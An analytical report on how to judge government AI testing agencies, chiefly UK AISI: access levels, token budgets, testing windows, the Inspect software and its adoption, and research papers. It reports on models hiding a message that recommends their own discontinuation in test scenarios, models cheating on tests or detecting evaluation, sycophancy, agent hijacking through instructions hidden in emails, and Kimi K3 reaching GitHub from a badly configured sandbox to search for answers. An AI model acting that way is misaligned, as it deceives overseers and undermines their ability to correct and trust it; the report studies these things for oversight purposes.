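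White-box access is complete access, which lets testers read and alter the model's internal activity and look for patterns in it that go with lying. Charnock and colleagues think this gives the most accurate results, and they cite studies in which such methods found dangerous abilities that question-and-answer tests had missed entirely.

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who sees the word probabilities can work out details of the model's design, such as its size, and one who can fine-tune the model might learn how to remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface. They suggest giving testers more access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box for a model with a significant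 jump in ability, and white-box for a step change.

By that scale, British testing up to 2025 was mostly shallow. UK AISI says in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it often had no fine-tuning access and may have underestimated models' maximum capabilities. In 2024 it had listed fine-tuning among the things evaluators need, along with a helpful-only model and regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best.

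Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose another scale, with four levels of assurance. The levels depend on how far an auditor has to take a company's word, and they apply to whole companies as well as single models. The paper puts the best current practice at the lowest level and regards the top two as not yet feasible. This scale suits an audit of a company's safety practices, but the access scale is easier to use for judging a testing agency, since a good test report states what access the testers had.

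The subjects tested vary just as much. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking, chemistry and biology, acting autonomously, escaping human control, the strength of safeguards and effects on society, while Zero Energy covers only hacking. A "yes" in a coverage table may therefore mean that an agency tested a model for one danger and left the others to the developer.

Testers are also less likely to miss a capability if they make more attempts. In UK AISI's tests on The Last Ones, its earlier cyber range, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, Digital Today reported. If the true success rate is 20%, a tester has about a 51% chance of seeing no successes in three attempts (0.8^3) and about an 11% chance in ten.

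### What a small computing budget hides

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, to keep tests affordable and comparable. A model that reaches the cap fails the task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, presents evidence that these caps had caused tests to understate models' abilities considerably.

For the technical paper behind the briefing, McFadyen and colleagues let each model run to a large token budget and recorded how much it had solved at each point along the way, rather than scoring it once at a single budget as before. They tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and hacking. On the main hacking set of 71 tasks, each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, compared with UK AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million.

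Models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took nearly 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. The institute also calculated models' time horizons, defined here as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

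The cap affects long tasks most because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in step with the time a person would need. It also affects newer models most, since they make better use of extra tokens. For models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If time horizons doubled every eight months at the smaller budget, they would double every five months at the larger one (8 ÷ 1.6). A government that relied on the smaller-budget test would overestimate how long it had to prepare.

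MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) told policymakers that lower-budget tests could distort decisions, including decisions on whether to release a model.

The finding has limits. On a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget, so extra tokens help mainly when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. In the hacking tests, the software told models whether an answer was correct, so they could keep trying until they got it right. That seems fair for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but it would overstate a model's ability in fields where mistakes go unnoticed.

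McFadyen and colleagues accept that low budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, but a 50-million-token budget is realistic even for an ordinary criminal. At that limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with Irregular from March 2026.

UK AISI knowingly kept the low token cap for some purposes. It explained that without the cap, the newest models succeed so often on its shorter hacking tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. In July it used the same cap to compare open-weight models with the leading closed ones, giving each model five attempts at 70 tasks. Newer and stronger models gain the most from extra tokens, so the four-to-seven-month lag it found for open-weight models may be an underestimate.

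A score is hard to interpret without the token budget used to get it. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives trustworthy results, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones.

### Trading number against depth

An agency with a fixed staff can test many models lightly or a few deeply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has 40 testers who each work 200 days a year and spend half their time building tests and writing up results. That leaves 4,000 days of staff time for testing, enough to give 40 models 100 days each or 10 models 400 days each.

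The release window adds a second limit. The most expert time that a model can get is:

- Expert-days per model = testers × working days in the window ÷ models in testing at once

In five working days, 40 testers can put in at most 200 expert-days, and only if they drop all other work. They can't complete the 400-day test in that time, even on a single model. If three developers release models in the same week, each model gets about 67 expert-days. In 20 working days, the same staff could put in 800 expert-days, enough for two of the deep tests.

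Agencies can get around part of this by preparing beforehand. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it designs its experiments and drafts the shape of the report before it receives a model. Zero Energy took five months to build and four days to use. Once a test like that exists, machines do most of the work inside the window, and running them has been cheap so far. Running 71 hacking tasks five times each, at about $10 per attempt, costs roughly $3,550 per model. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at Zero Energy cost about $2,000, based on the median price of $168 per attempt.

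That may not last. UK AISI expects tasks that would take a person weeks to need billions of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts cost about $2.30 per million tokens, so a billion would cost about $2,300. At that rate, five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost more than $800,000 for a single model.

Other kinds of test don't speed up in this way. Red-teaming requires experts to sit with the model, and an uplift study requires recruiting people and giving them time to do the task. Software can check whether a model has broken into a network, but judging laboratory advice takes more human effort. A short testing window therefore probably pushes an agency towards testing hacking skills and away from biology, regardless of which is more dangerous.

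In 2024, UK AISI tested models in tiers. The light tier was automated and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, the institute moved to a standard tier, which included some expert work and took another one to two weeks. The deepest tier, with full red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, could take several weeks.

This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but it works only if the lighter tests identify the models that need a closer look. The institute said at the time that it didn't know how often a lighter test would give false reassurance. Its July 2026 findings give a specific reason for concern, because a light automated test with a low token cap is most likely to underrate the newest models, which most need the deeper tests.

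### How long a window do testers need?

The clearest official figure for testing time is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Testers have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI's Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra began on Tuesday 10 November 2026, and OpenAI published the system card the following Tuesday. If the institute got the model when that test began, it had five working days.

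Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. UK AISI also wants enough time to check the quality of its results and report back before release, because later findings can't change the developer's decision.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US federal government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The order rules out any mandatory licensing. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

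The American figure of 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 working days, is close to the European one, but it is a maximum, while the European figure is a minimum. A developer who hands over a model two days before release still complies with the order. The American period ends at the first release to trusted partners, who may get the model well before the public does, so the government could have access more than 30 days before the public.

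The order also limits depth because it covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) selects for their ability to hack. A model that was unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not be covered. The order doesn't guarantee that the Commerce Department's testing centre gets the full window, since the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA lead the design of the framework and NIST only advises. By 3 August the administration had settled the details, but a White House official did not say what it would measure or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

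Longer testing windows tie up the developer's staff and may delay a release. They can also undermine the test, because developers keep changing a model until release. After 20 working days, the version the agency tested may differ a good deal from the one that is released.

In 2024, UK AISI suggested getting round this by doing most of the testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the final one. It admitted that nobody had worked out how similar the two models need to be. Its experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the degree of similarity matters. The institute tested one version, then a newer one, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. An agency that had used all its testing time on the earlier version would have missed this result.

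## What does open evaluation software such as Inspect show?

An agency needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but it can write and publish software on its own. The best-known example is Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation platform. Anyone can download it, read the code and check whether it works, which outsiders can't do with the institute's confidential tests.

### How Inspect runs a test

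Inspect does the work that almost every AI test has in common, such as sending questions to a model, marking the answers and keeping a record. The tester writes only the part that is particular to the test, usually as a short file in the programming language Python. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the current documentation, that file defines a task with three parts:

- The dataset is a table of samples. Each sample has an input, usually a question, and a target, which is the ideal answer or some guidance for marking.
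- The solver produces an answer to each sample. It may simply pass the question to the model, or it may run the model as an agent.
- The scorer marks the answers. It can compare text, ask a model to judge, or follow a rule that the tester has written.

One example in the documentation tests whether a model gives sound advice on computer security. A sample question asks how to store passwords securely in a database. The target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. (Hashing scrambles a password in a way that is very hard to reverse, and a salt is random data added to each password first.) The question goes through these steps:

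1. The tester types a command that names the task and the model.
2. Inspect reads the question from the dataset. The solver adds an instruction telling the model to reply in a few words, as a computer security expert.
3. The solver sends both to the model and collects the reply. Suppose it is "Use Argon2 with a different salt for each user."
4. The scorer asks a grading model whether the reply matches the target. It should mark this one correct, although the wording is different. It should mark "Encrypt them and hide the key" wrong.
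5. Inspect does the same for the other samples, works out the overall score and saves a log, which the tester can open in a web browser.

A scorer can also report the standard error, a measure of how much the score might vary by chance. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points, so another model that scores 84% may be no better.

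In this example, the model under test grades its own answers by default. The tester can choose another grader, as the documentation's sample command does, but Inspect will run the test either way. Good software leaves many decisions like this to the user.

### Testing agents

Tests of agents have the same three parts. In one of the documentation's examples, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The solver runs a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, uses a tool such as the command line, reads the result and starts again. The model gets three attempts and a limit of 30 messages, and the scorer checks only whether the hidden string appears in the answer. Testers can also limit the tokens, time or money a model may use. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the token limit had hidden much of the newest models' ability.

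An agent writes its own commands, which could do damage, so Inspect runs them in a sandbox. AISI describes this as an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems and data. The simplest sandbox is a container on the tester's own computer, and more demanding tests can use separate virtual machines.

The log keeps the whole exchange, including the model's messages, the commands it ran and the results. The institute's staff need transcripts like this to catch models that cheat. They can also run the same test, with the same questions and marking, on another model by changing the model name in the command. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers and with open-weight models on a tester's own machines.

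### From one tool to a collection

J.J. Allaire, a software engineer who had worked on the programming tools RStudio and Quarto, led Inspect's development at UK AISI. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) said Inspect's purpose was to encourage collaboration on AI safety testing, particularly in the public sector. A first version appeared on the main public index of Python software on 3 April 2024, and UK AISI dates the open release to May. When UK AISI announced the release, its chair wasn't sure how common it was for governments to publish open-source software.

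That November, UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a shared library of ready-made tests, with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. Before then, anyone who wanted to run a published test often had to rely on research code that nobody maintained. The library had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026.

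The institute has kept adding tools around Inspect. It published a sandboxing toolkit in August 2025. In October 2025 it published ControlArena, for experiments on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. In 2026 it released optstop, which ends a test once the result is precise or stable enough, and Transect, which helps testers follow what an agent did.

In June 2026, UK AISI also published a guide to everything a testing team needs besides the test software. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists five layers: running tests, isolating them, managing and auditing calls to model providers, giving researchers a place to work, and finding enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models. The institute suggests that other organisations use the guide to build "their own AISI".

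UK AISI no longer develops all of this software alone. The documentation now credits both the institute and a group called Meridian Labs, and by June 2026 the institute described Allaire as Meridian's founder. UK AISI's list of extensions credits Inspect Scout, the transcript tool, to Meridian. A London nonprofit called Generality Labs now maintains the shared library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the library's 23 November release.

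Inspect has become harder to use in judging the institute. In 2024 it was good evidence of what the institute's own staff could build, but by 2026 it is partly evidence of what people outside the institute can build. An observer can't easily tell how much of the original skill remains in government.

### Who uses it

The American centre is the best-documented government user of Inspect outside Britain because it has described its own use. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) called Inspect the framework it "uses to run evaluations". It had also built a system on top of Inspect to catch cheating, since it had too many transcripts for people to read. Three different reviewer models read each transcript and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that it shows signs of cheating. The centre's published results count cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

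METR built its own evaluation platform, Vivaria, in 2023. In January, METR (2026) announced that it had moved its evaluations to Inspect and expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. On the page for *Vivaria*, METR recommends that new projects consider Inspect instead. METR has since built *Hawk*, which anyone can install to run Inspect tests on cloud computers.

The research group Apollo also gave up its own software for Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* reports that the group had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework, then tried Inspect for three months and decided to build all new tests on it.

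There is less evidence about other users. UK AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and the sandboxing toolkit, but doesn't name them. Arcadia Impact, which managed the shared library in 2025, listed the American research organisation RAND among the library's users. The institute's June 2026 account of Inspect's users mentions companies but names no frontier developer. Frontier developers may well use Inspect internally, but a testing agency's reputation shouldn't rest on that guess.

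### Why use is stronger evidence than release

Adoption by experts is better evidence of an agency's ability than published code, because it is much harder to get and an agency can post a program that nobody ever runs. Apollo expected switching to Inspect to take weeks of work, bring new bugs, and leave it with less control over design. It would also have to wait for someone else to add features it needed, and it disagreed with some of Inspect's design decisions. It switched anyway, partly because it had confidence in the people behind the software. Apollo's staff often got good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and the Inspect team added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

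People who test models for a living examined the institute's engineers for three months and judged them highly competent. Few of the institute's other outputs are examined like this by outsiders who would suffer the consequences of a wrong judgment.

Apollo's and METR's choice of Inspect should be discounted a little as evidence. Apollo wanted a common standard because it had found it difficult to convert its tests into its partners' formats. Once a tool becomes the standard, people will adopt it for compatibility even if another tool is slightly better. Apollo and METR also weren't strangers to the British government. METR had shown its work to British officials before the Bletchley summit, and Apollo expected both sides to benefit because its needs overlapped with the institute's.

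Compatibility explains why an evaluator would want a shared tool, but not why it would keep using one that crashed or gave false scores. METR runs its published measurements on Inspect, so an error in Inspect could become an error in METR's results. METR therefore has a strong reason to look for problems, and it contributes fixes and features to the code.

### Measuring adoption

| Measure | Latest figure found | Value as evidence |
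|---|---|---|
| Use in other organisations' published tests | CAISI and METR both run theirs on Inspect | High |
| Maintenance | 116 releases in the year to 26 September 2026 | High |
| Contributors | More than 240 by June 2026 | Fairly high, if many are outsiders |
| Downloads | 115.5 million in total, 3.7 million in 30 days | Low |
| Stars on the code repository | 2,170 in June 2026 | Low |

The release count is the number of dated versions listed in UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), about one every three days. Work has continued since then, and the shared library's November release needs Inspect 0.3.285 or later, 14 version numbers after September's 0.3.271. The institute has given less attention to Inspect Cyber, an add-on for building hacking tests. The latest version listed in UK AISI's *inspect-cyber 0.1.0* (2025) is still the first, from June 2025.

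Contributors are a good sign because each one has understood the code well enough to change it. But the total of 240 includes the institute's own staff, and it counts someone who corrected one line the same as someone who built a major feature. The number of outsiders who have contributed repeatedly would be better evidence.

Downloads are a weak measure of how widely Inspect is used. The figures in the table come from pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* and include automated traffic. Many software teams set their systems to reinstall every component each time someone changes the code, so a single team making 100 changes a day could account for 3,000 downloads a month. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations also keep a full copy of the public index of Python software, and their systems download every new release automatically, whether or not anyone there uses it. A program with a release every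 three days gets more of these downloads than one with a release every year. The most downloaded version in the recent figures was one from April, months out of date, which probably means that automated systems were fetching it.

A star is a bookmark that takes one click. Good First Issue, the source of the figure in the table, also lists 550 forks, which are copies people have made of the code. A fork can be the start of serious work, but many people make one and never return to it.

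These figures don't measure whether the tests work. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000 to keep the shared library running. It had asked for funding for three full-time-equivalent staff, up from 1.5, but the institute's budget cut it to 1.2. Six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI had sent detailed feedback. The problems included tests that crashed and tests that failed silently, for example because a tool was set up badly or a model had cheated unnoticed. Users didn't trust some tests enough to skip their own checks, so several teams were repeating the same checks.

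Some of the same people praised the library warmly, and private donors provided the money. The library was popular but short of maintenance, and a download count would have measured only its popularity. Part of the trouble was that researchers had written many of the tests for academic papers, while agencies were now using them in high-stakes work such as testing models before release.

### Tools from other governments

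Other governments have also published testing software, intended for different users. NIST's Dioptra, released in 2024, measures how far attacks such as tampered training data damage a machine-learning model. Singapore's Project Moonshot, released the same year by the government-backed AI Verify Foundation, helps companies test applications built on language models. Observers can judge both as they would Inspect, by their dated releases, outside contributors and the results other people publish with them.

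Dioptra is NIST's own tool, yet CAISI, which is part of NIST, runs its evaluations on Britain's Inspect. This makes Dioptra poor evidence of whether the American centre can test frontier models, though not a bad tool, since it does a different job. Apollo and METR dropped their own frameworks for Inspect, but no leading evaluator is known to have done the same for Dioptra or Moonshot.

A smaller American project is better evidence. AgentDojo is a set of tests by researchers at ETH Zurich for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do harm. In February 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published its own version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, adapted to run on Inspect. The institute fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks, and added new ones in which the attacker tries to steal data in bulk or run code on the victim's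 machine.

The Zurich researchers accepted most of the American institute's bug fixes and data-theft tasks into their original AgentDojo. The shared British library also includes AgentDojo, and UK AISI's *AgentDojo* credits the American institute with extending it for a joint exercise. This work is probably little known outside the field, but its acceptance by the experts who knew the tests best is stronger evidence of skill than thousands of GitHub stars.

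A 24-country assessment, described later, also counts foreign use of an agency's tools when it scores governments. Britain does well on that measure, and the United States gets some credit for improving tools it didn't start.

### What the public software leaves out

Inspect shows that the institute could hire good engineers and let them work. Its features also reflect problems that testers run into. A team that had never run a long agent test might not think to limit its cost, isolate its code or save every step for someone to read. Releasing Inspect was also a public service, whatever it shows about competence, because it saved others from repeating the work.

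Inspect can send questions to a model and record the replies, but this doesn't show that the institute can find out whether the model is dangerous. That also requires people who know which steps in making a pathogen are hard, can write questions that separate real understanding from textbook knowledge, and can recognize when a model's answer would work in a laboratory.

Software such as Inspect cannot ensure that a tester sets up a test properly. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier Security, an outside company, used Inspect to build a test environment with network settings that let the model download the test's public files and search them for solutions.

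That case also shows why an agency keeps its best tests private. Once a test is public, a model with internet access can look up the answers, and developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some questions about biology or weapons would be dangerous to publish at all. An agency's most valuable tests may therefore be ones that outsiders never see, and the software it releases leaves out the most sensitive material.

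Several governments are building private tests. In July 2026, the UK and US institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on what CAISI called "a small set of public and private benchmarks". The EU AI Office has sought contractors to develop new evaluation tools that will stay private to the Commission, according to the tender notice in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way to keep a test secret even from the developer whose model is being tested. The auditing organisation AVERI sent encrypted prompts to a secure area of Google's hardware, where the model processed them using code both sides had approved. Google never saw the prompts, and AVERI never saw the model's weights. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's institute ran a separate evaluation, using its own private prompts to draw out content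 that would be harmful in Singapore. Download counts for Inspect and Moonshot would not reflect any of this work.

On this indicator, an agency with popular software and weak private tests would outscore one with excellent private tests and no public software. Software is better evidence when an agency also publishes test reports, because readers can then see whether the people who built the tool also use it well.

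### Does it make the agency's results reproducible?

A defender of the software indicator could reply that Inspect lets outsiders rerun the agency's own tests. If an agency publishes its code as well as its scores, outsiders can check both.

An outsider with a modest budget could check some published results by running the same tests on an open-weight model and comparing the scores. CAISI has published models' scores on public tests such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The shared library makes such tests much easier to repeat. A member of UK AISI's staff noted, in support of Arcadia Impact's appeal, that CAISI built its own version of Cybench from the one in the library.

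The argument is weaker for the results that matter most to a government. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes ran American closed models with their safeguards switched off. An outsider could try to repeat the public parts of the test on Kimi K3, whose weights are available, but the versions of the American models sold to customers have their safeguards on. Outsiders cannot run the private tests on any of these models.

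Even on public tests, using the same software doesn't guarantee the same result. Tests rely on other programs, and Arcadia Impact warned that a change in one of them can stop a test from working, or make it work differently without anyone noticing. Inspect had more than 100 versions in a year, so an outsider would also need to know which version the agency used, along with the prompts, the token limit and the other settings that a good report discloses.

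Rerunning a test unchanged also can't reveal that it was the wrong test. If an agency set the token limit too low, an outsider who copied its settings would get the same low score, and the agreement would look reassuring. Raising the limit would expose the mistake. Open software makes it easy for outsiders to change settings in this way, which may be more useful than exact repetition, but only for the tests and models they can access.

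Inspect has one advantage over test reports as an indicator because it doesn't depend on access to models. In September 2026, when developers were holding back new models from UK AISI, ten new versions of Inspect appeared on the public index. Anyone judging the institute by its pre-release tests that month would have seen a sudden decline, but its software releases showed that work on the tools continued as usual.

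## What do an agency's research papers show?

Research papers are evidence of what an agency's scientists can do, as software such as Inspect is for its engineers. Agencies often keep much of a test secret when they report its results, but a paper has to explain a new measurement in enough detail for other specialists to find its mistakes. A good paper therefore shows that staff can design a measurement, run it on a large scale and defend it against expert criticism. Four UK AISI papers from 2025 and 2026 show quite different skills.

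### An experiment on 76,977 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far chatbots can change people's political opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale. Most then discussed the issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular view. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Everyone then rated the statements again. The size of the effect is the difference between the average final rating of those who had such a conversation and that of a control group who did not.

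Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so the training that developers do after the initial run seems to matter more than size. Telling a chatbot to fill its argument with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

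The facts were often wrong. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, against 78% without it. The researchers used a model to check 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers also reviewed a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings largely agreed with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims were probably a by-product and not the cause of the persuasion.

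An uplift study requires the same skill. But surveying opinions online is much easier than watching novices work in a laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot outside a paid study.

### Separating a tendency from a trick

Tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, are easy to get wrong. Researchers testing whether a model resists being replaced may rewrite a scenario until the model resists, then mistake behavior their rewriting produced for a general desire to survive.

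Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) had to rewrite their first scenarios for *Propensity Inference* because they produced almost no bad behaviour. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers tried each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of conditions, not just the combination they expected to work. They also registered their main questions in advance.

The researchers built 11 scenarios to test for unsanctioned behaviour. In one, a model chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model counts as unsanctioned. The researchers varied 12 features independently, such as whether the model is under threat and whether people will review its actions. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Doubling the odds raises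 a 1% rate to about 2%, or a 33% rate to 50%.

Six of the features would matter to a scheming agent. The other six, such as the date and the wording of instructions, had less to do with strategy. Each group explained about half of what the researchers could predict. When giving a model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's goals, had a clear effect, it was the expected one in 92% of cases. But whether the bad action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that models weren't carefully calculating the consequences.

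Järviniemi and colleagues admit they can't say whether half is a lot. Some models also detected that they were being tested. The paper is still good evidence of competence, because it shows staff looking for ways their own method could mislead them. The team released its code and transcripts, so a critic can redo the statistics without paying for 628,653 new samples.

### A cheap experiment and an expensive one

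Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (*Ask Don't Tell*, 2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and had a model turn each into ten non-questions, ranging from plain statements to firm convictions. They gave all 440 prompts to three models. Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy scores for the other prompts were 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the paper's 15-point scale, and they rose with the user's apparent certainty.

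The team then used the finding to design a remedy. Having a model rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. So the institute's staff could find a cause, isolate it and test a practical fix at modest expense. The grading is a weak point because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers and were also two of the three models under test, and Sonnet 4.5 gave consistently higher marks. The statistical analysis allows for this, and the remedy still came out ahead, but the absolute scores depend on the grader. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the prompts were also artificial and the exchanges only one turn long.

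The most demanding of the four papers required the researchers to train their own models. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and developers usually release their weights. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

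The largest unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins much better than the smallest did. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of that gain, though they improved as much as the unfiltered models on other proteins. But further training on the missing data undid this protection, restoring the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

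This comparison needs two models that are identical except for their training data, so an agency that only tests other people's models usually can't run it. The evidence is limited because the team trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured predictions about proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

The paper also tempered some of the institute's earlier optimism. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material with harmful uses out of a language model's training text. Attackers then needed up to 10,000 steps of further training to restore the lost knowledge. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced that work, Casper, who was at UK AISI, said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues calculated that an attacker who already had suitable data could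 undo this protection for less than $100. An agency whose staff publish such a result about their colleagues' work is probably not just producing publicity.

### Whose skill is it?

| Paper | Authors at UK AISI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 of 10 | Preprint, then *Science* |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 7 of 10 | Peer-reviewed conference paper |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 5 of 5 (one has since left) | Preprint |
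| Dubois and colleagues | 4 of 4 | Preprint |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 7 of 12 | Preprint |

Author counts are at best a rough guide to an agency's ability. According to the contribution list in the persuasion paper, five people designed the experiments. Only two were at UK AISI, and both also held posts at Oxford. The other three were at the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. Institute staff helped train and host the models, which is useful work but little evidence of whether the institute could design the next such study alone.

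Universities have their own reasons to claim credit. Oxford's announcement of *Deep Ignorance* listed Oxford first among the three organisations behind the paper, ahead of the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI. Only two of the ten authors gave an Oxford affiliation, and both also gave UK AISI. Anyone who counts papers by institution will credit this one in full to all three.

Grants also make it harder to judge an agency's staff from its papers. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, which had £27 million from the institute and its partners. Papers from those projects will be useful evidence that the institute can pick good researchers, but not that its own staff can test a model. The propensity and sycophancy papers are the easiest to credit to the institute because every author worked there.

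### What other agencies publish

The American centre no longer publishes its assessments of models, but it still publishes technical papers. Under the centre's newest name, NIST lists both the draft on uplift studies and a set of practices for preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. Anyone who judged the centre only by its model assessments would wrongly conclude that it had stopped publishing.

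Most of these American papers are guidance or reviews. A March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after release, by eight named authors, draws on three workshops and a literature review (NIST, 2026). It shows that the centre's staff know the field, but not that they can run an experiment. Two of the centre's other publications come closer to showing that. In December 2025 the centre described how it catches models that cheat, and early in 2026 NIST published a paper on the statistics of AI tests. That paper separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions it hasn't seen, according to ExecutiveGov.

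Draft guidance also gets a kind of expert review. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026, and on the last day Princeton researchers submitted findings on the reliability of AI agents (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)). Unlike a journal's reviewers, they could not block publication. An observer also has to check which part of NIST wrote a document. In August 2026 NIST released a draft framework for designing AI tests, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) credits it to NIST without mentioning the testing centre.

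Japan AISI's guidance on responding to AI incidents is also advice rather than an experiment. It proposes judging systems partly by whether people can observe and contain them. The Korean, Singaporean and EU bodies belong to the international network, which publishes good practice and open questions under its own name, so readers can learn little about any single member from those documents. Counting papers in English would also underestimate an agency that writes mainly in Korean or Japanese for its own country's companies.

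### Measuring research, and the price of it

Peer review is the most familiar measure. *Science* accepted the persuasion study, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted *Deep Ignorance*, so outside experts examined both. But review is slow. The persuasion team recruited its first participants on 4 December 2024, and the article appeared exactly a year later. By then, stronger models had replaced the newest ones in the study, GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok 3. The team shortened the wait by posting a preprint in July 2025, but preprints can also lag behind new models. The newest models in the propensity paper, a preprint from April 2026, were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview that same month.

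The delay in publication matters more for a warning about one model than for findings about how persuasion works, which may hold for later models. Papers are therefore poor evidence that an agency can test a new model in five days.

Citations show that other researchers have noticed a paper. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how tag questions affect sycophancy in 106 models, cites *Ask Don't Tell*, which came out five months earlier. That is quick, but a citation can be a passing mention or a criticism. Papers about chatbots flattering people will also probably attract more citations than papers about laboratory safety.

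Replication is better evidence, but it is rarer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate experiment that used four newer models and also tried an information-based prompt. The issues and models were different, so the study can test the general idea but not the exact percentages. Whether others can repeat a study exactly depends on what the agency releases. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and replication materials. Maiwald and colleagues described their methods in detail but withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code, because these could help someone undo the safeguard. Scoring agencies by how easily others can repeat their work would penalise that sensible decision.

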